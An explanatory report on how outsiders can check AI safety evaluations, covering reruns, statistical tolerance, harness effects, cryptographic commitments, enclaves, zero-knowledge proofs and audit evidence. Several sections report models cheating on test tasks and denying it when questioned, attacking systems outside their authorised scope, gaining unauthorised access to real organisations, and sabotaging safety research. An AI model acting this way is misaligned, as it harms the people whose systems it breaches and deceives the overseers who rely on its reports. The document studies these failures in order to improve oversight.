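Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, so an assessor can keep a copy and run the same checkpoint years later, whatever the developer does in the meantime. The results can still depend on the evaluation settings. *SafetyRepro* (2026) compared three small open-weight models under settings that researchers commonly use. On every benchmark it used, the choice of settings alone could change which model in a pair looked safer.

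A company that hosts a model on its own servers can change it at any time. OpenAI says that the scores it reports for older models may come from versions updated after launch, and so may differ from the scores it published at launch. An outsider who reruns a test through the public service also has to trust the company about which checkpoint produced the answers, unless someone can prove it technically.

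Outsiders may also run into safeguards that the developer switched off for its own tests. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tried to recreate security incidents involving AI agents. In 30 of the replications, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, which revealed something about the filter but not how the model would have behaved without it. Open-weight models have the opposite problem, because an assessor can test the downloaded model but not the filters a company puts around its hosted version.

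Sometimes outsiders can't rerun an evaluation because the model is no longer available. By the time Simula published its analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order. Simula also found that outsiders couldn't have reproduced several of the card's strongest results anyway, because Anthropic had relied on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The reports it reviewed from OpenAI and Google had similar problems.

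Assessors with special access can avoid much of this, but usually have to work fast. Apollo had three days with Astra. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, got four business days. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted. In four days, an assessor can repeat one test a few times, but has little time to write new items and check that they are fair.

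### The specimen counted twice

In the invented system card, the model refused 96% of 500 harmful requests. If the other 20 answers were all harmful, the rate of harmful answers was 4%. An assessor then runs 300 new requests of the same kind and finds 21 harmful answers, or 7%. Critics could say that the true rate is almost twice what the company reported, while the company could call the difference noise.

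A standard calculation shows how often a gap this large would appear by chance. Together, the two runs produced 41 harmful answers to 800 requests, or 5.1%. If that were the true rate in both runs, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.051 × 0.949 × (1/500 + 1/300)) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. The observed difference of 3 points is about 1.86 times as large (z ≈ 1.86). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big, in one direction or the other, about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06). By the usual 5% convention, the assessor hasn't shown that the rates differ.

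But the assessor hasn't confirmed the company's figure either. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 points in the company's favour to 6.4 points against it. If the true rates really were 4% and 7%, a comparison of this size would detect the difference slightly less than half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, each group would need about 900 requests. If the company's sample stays at 500 requests, the assessor would need at least 1,700.

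At a rate of 4%, the assessor would have expected 12 harmful answers but found 21, and a slightly stricter grader could account for the nine extra. Before running another thousand requests, the two sides should exchange transcripts and score each other's. If the assessor had used the company's own 500 requests, the two sides could also have compared the answers one by one, which usually takes fewer items to detect a difference. If the 300 new requests were variations on 30 templates, they would provide less information than the calculation assumes.

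The company and the assessor should therefore agree before the run how close the results have to be. For example, they could count the figure as reproduced only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between -3 and +3 percentage points. Here the interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 points, so the rerun would not count as a reproduction. With about 730 requests in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of passing if both true rates were 4%. They should also decide what happens if the rerun, like this one, neither confirms nor refutes the figure under their rules.

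If the company and the assessor wait until the results are in to choose a rule, each can pick the one that suits it. An assessor concerned only that the company had understated the harm could use a one-sided test, which is reasonable if chosen beforehand. Its p-value would be about 0.03, so the same 21 answers would count against the company.

Anyone who reruns an evaluation needs to allow for variation between runs. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) scored models on a 100-point safety scale and found that, for the safer models, a single run typically landed 8.3 points from the average of ten. A 3-point tolerance would be too tight for single runs of that test. The average of nine runs was typically only 0.9 points away, partly because those nine were drawn from the same ten.

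Statistical tests can't determine how large a difference between the published and rerun results has to be to matter. As in an audit, that depends largely on whether one of the company's thresholds lies between the two figures.

### One model with several scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had OpenAI's final checkpoint and an established set of software tasks, but the model kept cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

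METR normally counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, the estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, but it also removed all the data for several long tasks, so the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. An assessor who rescored the same transcripts under a different rule could therefore report a result more than twenty times as high as METR's.

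There is a case for each of the three rules, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding and exploiting a hidden flaw takes skill. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's developer.

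Other assessors have had the same problem. AISI found that every model it tested on its cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often did not admit it when questioned afterwards, so someone has to read the transcripts. AISI has released a tool, Transect, to help evaluators do this, according to its website.

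Changing the harness can have an equally large effect. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, which is how OpenAI designed the model to work.

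OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the model kept its reasoning and condensed its history. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, because readers can use the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see how a model performs with the features its developer built for it.

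Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this comparison without explaining that the harnesses differed.

ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, but companies often argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do something dangerous. A developer could support such a claim by testing the model in a bare harness that makes it look weak, and an assessor who used the same harness would confirm the score. To check a claim that a model can't do something, the assessor should also test the model with the strongest harness a capable user could build.

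### Attempts to reproduce safety results

Outsiders seem to have published few direct repeats of the safety tests in developers' system cards. The closest examples mostly use different models or different tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often did about as well as Anthropic's best public models, or better. OpenAI had seen similar results internally and said that Anthropic's tests reinforced them. The confirmation is stronger because it came from a competitor using different tests. But the companies agreed about which of OpenAI's models did best, and a reader of a system card needs to know how often a model fails.

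*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two scenarios that Anthropic had published in 2025, one about blackmailing an executive and the other about corporate espionage. All 48 attempts produced refusals, some of which were cut off when the answer ran out of space. Newer models might be safer, or they might know these famous scenarios. The researchers had decided in advance that if nothing harmful happened, they would conclude that the scenarios couldn't measure the method they were testing, not that the method had failed. They recommended harder and less public scenarios for future work.

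*Replication of Agentic Security Events* was larger and had a stated rule for success. It ran five models through each recreated incident, and through control versions where there were any. It rated 32 replications as supported and 23 as suggestive, while 51 did not reproduce and 2 had no control. An incident counted as reproduced for a model if at least one session was harmful. That rule works for testing whether something can happen at all, but it would be a poor rule for checking a refusal rate. The 51 failures to reproduce don't prove the models safe, because the models could still have caused harm in as many as 11% to 20% of sessions.

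The most informative comparison tests whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised limits. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier route to the answer in a nearby system the models weren't authorised to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's system card says Astra is better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope".

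AISI tested the same claim differently, by simulating a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and watching whether the model attacked outside software projects. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra was therefore more dangerous than Sol in this test, although it had been much safer than Sol in OpenAI's.

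The two results are compatible. OpenAI's test had one kind of forbidden shortcut, while AISI's depended on how a model interpreted an incomplete instruction. In an earlier set of results included in OpenAI's card, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI warns that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and might act differently elsewhere. Even so, a reader who had seen only OpenAI's test would have been far too confident in the general claim, and repeating that test a hundred times would probably have made them more confident.

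AISI also runs its own set of tests on models from different companies, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). Each model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and AISI checks whether it sabotages safety research. The first four models tested included a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. AISI later tested Astra and found no unprompted sabotage. Having the same outsider test several companies' models avoids some of the problems of comparing system cards, though a model can recognise AISI's simulations too.

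### What a successful rerun leaves unchecked

A company can report selectively and still pass a rerun. Suppose it runs a test like the one in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* five times and publishes only the best score. With the variation reported in that paper, the published score would be about 6 points too high on average. An assessor's single run would probably score lower, but few people would find a 6-point gap suspicious in a test whose scores can vary by nearly 19 points. A company could also run ten different tests and publish only the four that went well, and all four might reproduce perfectly. To catch this, an assessor needs a list of every test the company ran, which a rerun doesn't provide.

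The test may also have little to do with the danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to be sure that results mean much outside the test settings. On September 9, six days after publishing its card, OpenAI added a similar caution that its planted shortcuts covered only two services in unusually difficult hacking tasks. AISI's simulated network in Zero Energy had no human defenders, so even a perfect repeat would reveal little about the danger to a company with a good security team.

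A developer can also claim more than its result shows. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cited a test, apparently the one with planted shortcuts, in which GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI described this as one way it tests alignment, and told users they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". An assessor might reproduce both percentages exactly and still not know whether they justify that advice for someone who wants help with email or accounts.

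Simula found the same problem in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AISI's tests showed that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic reported the result, but Simula complained that the company did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

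## The case for technical proof of what was tested

An assessor who reruns a test through a company's public service has to trust the company about which checkpoint produced the answers. Readers of the system card have to trust the company even more, because it could have tested a different model, swapped some of the questions or edited the transcripts. Supporters of technical proof want to replace that trust with evidence that outsiders can check.

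Audrey Tang made this argument in *safety cases we can check together 2* (August 2026). Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, complained that outsiders can't confirm that a company tested the same system they are using, or that its transcript is complete. Software developers address a similar problem with reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code and get exactly the same file as the developer. Each component has a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and a list of these hashes identifies the whole product. AI models have no such list, so the "Model 4.5" people use tomorrow might not be the one they used today.

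Rebuilding a frontier model would mean repeating its training, which almost nobody could afford, so Tang proposes replaying the tests instead. The company would publish a hash with every version it deploys and record its system card tests in trusted hardware, with complete transcripts. It would also put a copy of the model in escrow and release it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models had overtaken it on every risk the company tracks. Anyone could then check the hash and replay the tests.

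A replay needs deterministic inference, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Companies would have to build this in, since identical settings don't guarantee identical outputs. The public might also wait years for a company to release a dangerous model, and would need other evidence in the meantime.

### Hash commitments

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string, the file's hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A company can therefore publish a file's hash today, keep the file secret, and prove later that it hasn't altered the file, a technique cryptographers call a commitment.

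Suppose the company in the invented system card commits to its refusal test. On Monday, it puts the 500 harmful requests, the scoring rule and a hash of the model's weights into one file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash in a dated public log. On Tuesday, it runs the test and publishes a hash of the 500 answers before anyone grades them. The graders count 480 refusals, or 96%.

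The company later gives an auditor the files, and the auditor computes the hashes again. Monday's hash wouldn't match if the company had removed 20 requests that the model answered and substituted easier ones, and Tuesday's hash wouldn't match if it had rewritten some answers after grading. The random number stops outsiders from guessing what is in the file. If a company published a hash of its score alone, without a random number, anyone could find the score by hashing all 501 possible scores and seeing which one matched.

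A hash published on Monday proves that the test file existed on Monday, but the company could have run the same test on Sunday and chosen it because the result was good. To prevent this, the company could commit to a pool of 10,000 requests and then use a random number, published later by an outside body, to select the 500 for the test. It could still practise on the whole pool, but it couldn't choose the 500 requests that made its model look best.

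Without that rule, a company can fairly easily pick a flattering sample. If a model's true refusal rate on such requests is 94%, it has about a 3% chance of refusing at least 480 in a random set of 500. A company that tried 20 sets would have almost an even chance of getting at least one result that good. If it had logged a commitment for every set, readers would see 20 entries and ask about the 19 it never opened, but they would see nothing wrong if it logged only the best one.

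Hashes also can't show where the answers came from. The company could write 500 polite refusals itself and commit to those.

### Trusted hardware

To prove that the committed model produced the answers, the company can run the test in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner can't read or change its contents. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the results with a key derived from that secret. An outsider can then check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and the hashes against those of software they have already inspected.

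*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a full evaluation built around an enclave. The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation, then the developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test, releases a single overall result, and signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test items. The statement goes into a public log. When customers use the model later, another enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ, so customers can confirm that they are using the model the auditor tested.

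The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors because their enclaves couldn't use graphics chips (GPUs). It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU outside an enclave, and cost about 48 times as much per token. They had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, though other differences in the setup contributed to the gap. An enclave can prove that a company made the compressed model from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

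Newer chips have reduced that slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, the protection reduced output by about 1% to 3%, including about 1.5% for a 229-billion-parameter model running on four GPUs. With standard, unadapted software, it reduced output by 30% to 40%. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection would withstand an attack.

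In August 2026, Google let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way. AVERI, an auditing institute, ran unused questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own questions. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see their questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). A 2024 trial of the same approach had used only GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of test data.

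Both sides may also have code they want to keep secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each side can black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can approve code without reading all of it.

The pilot fell short of this design. Google found it too much work to rewrite the model's software using only open-source components, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect or check against the list. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system, because each build requires Google's private signing keys. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation.

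Google's role matters because an enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider colludes with the chip's manufacturer. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. The enclave still protected AVERI's questions much better than Google's ordinary service would have, since the company could read them there. But a member of the public who suspected Google of cheating would have had little reason to change their mind. They would also have had no result to check, because AVERI's report to Google was confidential and nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

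Enclaves can also have security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, including that WhatsApp's system loaded configuration files after the chip had taken its hashes. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the weights or the questions.

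### Zero-knowledge proofs

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the model weights it used. Readers don't have to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud provider.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets a company prove a model's test results without revealing its weights. The tool converts the model into a long list of simple arithmetic steps and creates one key for producing proofs and another for checking them. The company runs the model on each test item as usual, then uses the proving key and the secret weights to prove that a model with the published hash gives that output for that input. Anyone with the checking key can check the proof. The company can publish all the proofs together, or create one more proof that reveals only the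 total score.

In 2024, proofs were quick to check but slow to produce. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, each proof took about 46 minutes to produce and less than three seconds to check, and producing it required a 219-gigabyte key. A language model also needs a separate proof for every token it writes. If the 500 answers in the invented system card averaged 100 tokens, the company would need 50,000 proofs, which would take one machine more than four years. Many machines could share the work, but these times are for a model 32,000 times smaller than the one Schnabl and colleagues tested. The figures come from one early tool and are a poor guide to current performance.

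South and colleagues suggest that a company could reply to customers immediately and produce a proof only when someone challenges a reply. Suppose a company secretly used a different model for 1% of its replies. Three hundred random challenges would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those replies, and the company couldn't produce a valid proof for it.

The company can keep the test secret too, but readers can learn very little from a score on a test that nobody else has seen. A zero-knowledge proof can cover a multiple-choice test from start to finish, because a computer can grade each answer by comparing two letters. Some tests are harder to cover because grading them takes judgement, such as deciding whether a half-answer counts as a refusal. If another AI model does the grading, the company has to prove that model's calculations as well. If people do it, the proof can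 cover the tested model's answers but not the score.

### Tests of model identity

Few customers receive a signature or a proof with their answers. They can still test statistically whether a service is running the model it claims to run. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the two sets of answers. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions where both have the same token. They then calculate

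distance = (average match within the trusted answers) + (average match within the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two sets).

If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. It rises when answers resemble others in their own set more than they resemble answers in the other set. To see how large it gets by chance, the researchers repeatedly draw both sets from the trusted copy and measure the distance between them. They flag a service only if its distance is larger than 95% of these chance distances, so they wrongly flag about 5% of faithful services.

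The test typically detected altered models 77.4% of the time, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The alterations included compression and watermarking, which hides an identifying statistical pattern in the text. The test was much weaker at detecting a slight reduction in numerical precision. It nearly always detected when a service had substituted a different model, but it distinguished the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

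In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than $1 each, and flagged 11. They would have expected to flag one or two by chance even if every service had been faithful. The results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about the same providers today.

Anyone can download Llama and use it as the trusted copy, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can detect a change by comparing Astra's answers from one month to the next, but they can't tell whether OpenAI released the model it tested. If a company published some signed answers when it ran its tests in an enclave, outsiders could compare the released model's answers with those.

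The method can also help customers who buy access through unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared such services with the official ones and found that one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave measurably different answers to mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that a service can pass without being faithful, because the test covers only the answers in the sample. A dishonest reseller could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model. A harmless watermark can also trigger a flag, so a service that fails isn't necessarily less safe.

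### A valid proof of the 96%

If every hash matches and every signature is genuine, readers know that this model gave these answers to these 500 requests, and that 480 of the answers count as refusals under the published rule. The proof doesn't show whether the requests were well chosen. A company could fill the test with crude requests that almost any model would refuse, and the proof would still be valid. South and colleagues concede that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

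Readers also can't tell which tests the company left out. An enclave can log every test run inside it, but not the tests the company runs elsewhere. To find those, an outsider would also have to monitor the company's other computers, which would take something like the hardware checks and inspections that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-4.

The same technology could provide better evidence that safeguards are active. If an enclave ran both the model and its filters, it could sign each reply together with the hashes of the software that produced it. Contractors using Anthropic's human-feedback platforms could then have noticed that the biological filters were missing, if someone had checked the signatures.

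Technical proof of what was tested would not establish that the risk is low. Even if OpenAI had backed GPT-6 Astra's clean result on the planted shortcuts with perfect cryptographic proof, the model would still have done worse than its predecessor in AISI's test.

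## Whether claims that cannot be rerun can still be checked

Reruns and cryptographic proofs both deal with computations, but much of a system card describes things that happened once, such as a laboratory trial, a week of attacks by outside experts or the meeting at which managers approved a release. Claims about these events can still be checked, since almost everything accountants check is also unrepeatable. An accountant can't rerun the purchase of a factory, but can read the contract, ask the bank about the payment and inspect the building.

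### What each kind of evidence can show

Auditors have six main ways to gather evidence about a past event, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest: recalculating a figure, observing something themselves, inspecting records, asking an outside party to confirm a fact, checking whether different accounts agree, and questioning staff.

Recalculating a figure leaves almost no doubt about the arithmetic, but the figure is still wrong if the entries behind it are false. Observation lets auditors see whether a filter blocks a request, but only while they are watching, and staff usually know when they are being watched.

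Auditors rely heavily on records because records cover the past. How much a record proves depends on who could have changed it and whether other records are missing. IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised) to Sustainability* (2021) points out that an auditor can work in two directions. The auditor can look for the record behind a published claim to test whether the event took place, or look for each record in the publication to test whether the company left anything out. If a card describes 12 weaknesses that outside testers found but the testers' log lists 15, an auditor who only looks up the 12 will find them all and miss the other three.

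An outsider's confirmation is stronger evidence than the company's own statement if the outsider knows the facts and has no reason to please the company. The IAASB suggests asking how far the company can influence the outsider, for example through a contract, and whether other sources contradict the outsider.

Consistency tests can expose errors, but a false account can still be consistent. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning but couldn't compare its descriptions with the underlying records.

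Questioning staff is weakest on its own, because people forget, guess and protect their employer. But it is often the best place to start, since an engineer may be able to tell an auditor in five minutes which log to request.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Whether AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon depends partly on what novices can do in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only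 group (6.6%).

Repeating the trial would take more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. It also wouldn't be an exact repeat, because AI companies have released newer models since the summer of 2025 and the original participants are no longer novices.

An auditor can still check much of a study that cannot be rerun. Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main outcome before participants started work. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a P value of 0.759 for the published results, which matches the paper. The random draw used numbers from a public source run by NIST, the US standards agency, at times registered in advance, so an auditor with the list of participants could repeat it. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from, but the two coordinators who collected them did, so an auditor would want to interview both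 coordinators.

The registered plans also make changes easier to spot. Hong and colleagues replaced the statistical test they first registered because so few participants succeeded. After the trial, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They made both changes before learning which participants were in which group, and they reported both.

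An auditor checking the effect of the new threshold would ask for the raw laboratory readings and recount the successes under the old one. Hong and colleagues published their plans and code but list no public source for individual participants' data, so outsiders can't do this recount. A few mistakes in the records would probably not have changed the main result. The AI group had four successes and the internet group had five, and the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant advantage.

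A company is more likely to make a mistake when summarising such a trial. It could accurately write that AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, but "AI doesn't help novices" would overstate the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but there were so few successes that they estimate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

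There were also signs that AI helped. On 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group succeeded. Among participants who attended regularly, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference. An auditor can use the registered plan to see which of these results the trial was designed to measure. But checking records from 2025 cannot show how much a newer model would help a novice.

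### Expert testing and staff surveys

Companies often report that outside experts attacked a model and found only minor problems. An auditor should ask which version the experts tested and how many hours they spent, and request their instructions, every transcript, and their original report, including drafts. The auditor should also search the transcripts for serious findings that the card leaves out.

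A company might also fix only the exact prompt that an expert used and leave the underlying cause in place. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading the successful attacks and checking that the company fixed the cause. One simple check is to try new wordings of the same request. This part of expert testing can therefore be rerun, even though the experts' original work cannot.

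An accurate description of the testing can still mislead. IAASB gives the example of a company that announces it has won Best Company of the Year. The statement may be true, but readers would think less of the award if it covered only a small part of the business or if most companies weren't eligible. Similarly, "independent experts tested the model" means much less if they spent two days on one kind of misuse. Even with a full description, nobody can know what a more skilled or patient attacker would have found.

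To check a staff survey, the auditor needs the questionnaire, the list of everyone invited, the original answers and any later correspondence. With these, the auditor can recount the answers in minutes and would catch an error like the one METR found in Anthropic's survey, where the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". The auditor could also privately contact a random selection of respondents, including those who gave reassuring answers.

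Some surveys leave too little evidence to check. In another IAASB example, hospital patients enter feedback on a terminal as they leave a department. If anyone can use the terminal, an accountant may be unable to support any conclusion about patient satisfaction. An anonymous online survey of AI staff could have the same problem if one person could answer twice. Even a perfectly recorded survey would not resolve METR's doubt about whether staff can judge a model accurately.

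### Training data and company procedures

Suppose a company says it removed information about dangerous biology from a model's training data. Hardly anyone could repeat the training, but the company may have records of where the data came from, what its filters removed and who changed the code. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking that the filters removed known kinds of harmful material, and tracing the model's worrying answers back to their source in the data.

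The filter's log would list what it removed, so the auditor has to sample the data the company kept to find what the filter missed. If 300 random documents contained nothing dangerous, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the documents were dangerous. In a collection of a billion documents, that could still leave nearly 10 million dangerous ones. Sampling can catch a filter that failed completely, but it can't show that a particular dangerous paper is absent.

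Descriptions of procedures are often ambiguous. IAASB describes a company that reports a policy of putting good customer service first. Readers can't tell whether the company merely has the policy, whether staff follow it, or whether it works. The claim "we review every serious alert" in a system card is ambiguous in the same way. Gomez and colleagues similarly distinguish a control's design from its operation. An auditor can check the design by reading the policy, but to check its operation they would have to select past alerts and find out what staff did about each. Even then, the auditor can't count alerts the system should have raised but didn't.

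### Safeguards and test conditions

To check a claim that safeguards were active, the auditor should ask for a list of every route to the model, then for the configuration records, logs and incident reports for each. The likely failure is that a route was overlooked, as the contractor platforms were in Anthropic's case. Records can also disappear before anyone looks at them. Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative audit finding in which a company deleted data under its normal retention rules before it could investigate an incident.

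A company can also be wrong about the conditions in which it tests its models. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems. The tests used environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies meant that the models did have access, and neither company knew.

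Several of the usual procedures would probably have failed here. Anthropic's staff would have told an auditor that the tests had no internet access, Irregular would presumably have confirmed it, and the auditor would have found the same claim in the written prompt. All three pieces of evidence depended on the same mistaken belief, though they would have looked independent. The affected organisations couldn't have helped either, since the two Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

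Reviewing the test's design wouldn't have been enough either. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that such reviews can't catch errors that emerge only when someone runs the test. The simplest check would have been to try opening a web page from a test machine beforehand. Anthropic wrote that checking the connections in advance and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

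After the runs, the logs were the best evidence. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, so the auditor would have had to search the whole set by computer.

The set was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained in September that the company had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts and the agents had missed some. Anthropic discovered this while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and then found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and reported no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still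 find all four about one time in sixteen.

METR was due to carry out an independent investigation, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. METR could start by asking for a list of every test environment and checking it against the transcripts it received, since a missing set is hard to notice from the transcripts alone. Transcripts can also be false. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined in that earlier investigation were spoofed.

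Irregular also published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. An expert told The Record that one of the company's sentences was "probably true as intended" but could mislead because of where it appeared. A test partner's confirmation needs the same scrutiny as the AI company's own statements, especially when both were involved in the mistake.

It isn't clear that Anthropic ever misdescribed these test conditions to the public. The false statement described in its July disclosure was in the prompt given to the models. Anthropic said that most of its cybersecurity test environments had no internet connection, but it didn't cite any earlier system card or other publication that described Irregular's environments. If a card had said that these tests had no internet access, it would have been wrong, and readers could not have discovered this without access to the logs.

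### Promises about future conduct

An auditor can check a promise to pause a dangerous release by looking at board minutes, budgets and signed contracts, much as an accountant checks a net-zero target. Gomez and colleagues also suggest looking for past cases where the company's safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision. A company that has never delayed anything may have built safe models, but the auditor should ask how close any of them came to a threshold.

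A promise can fail because the company never assigned staff or money to it, or because managers rewrite it when it becomes expensive. The IAASB distinguishes future events that people can later observe from hypothetical ones that may never happen. "We will publish our next risk report by March" is easy to check in March, but "We would pause if a model crossed this threshold" may go untested for years, and the first test could come when the company has the most to lose by pausing.

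### Whether anyone can assure a judgement

Sceptics can argue that nobody can vouch for a company's judgement that risk is low, because there are no agreed criteria for assessing it. Supporters of auditing can reply that an auditor can check the evidence behind the judgement, how the company reached it, and who disagreed, without having to agree with it.

An auditor can list the documents that managers read before they approved a release, and check the dates. A test report finished a week after the release can't have informed the decision, even if the card cites it as a reason. The auditor can also ask whether managers saw the worst results or only a summary.

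Dissent is harder to find because people may not write it down. METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had acted as a whistleblower over its 2025 pilot risk report or the evidence behind it. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to read unredacted board minutes to find out whether a release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. But staff may write less candid minutes if they know an auditor will read them. Private interviews would help, particularly with former employees.

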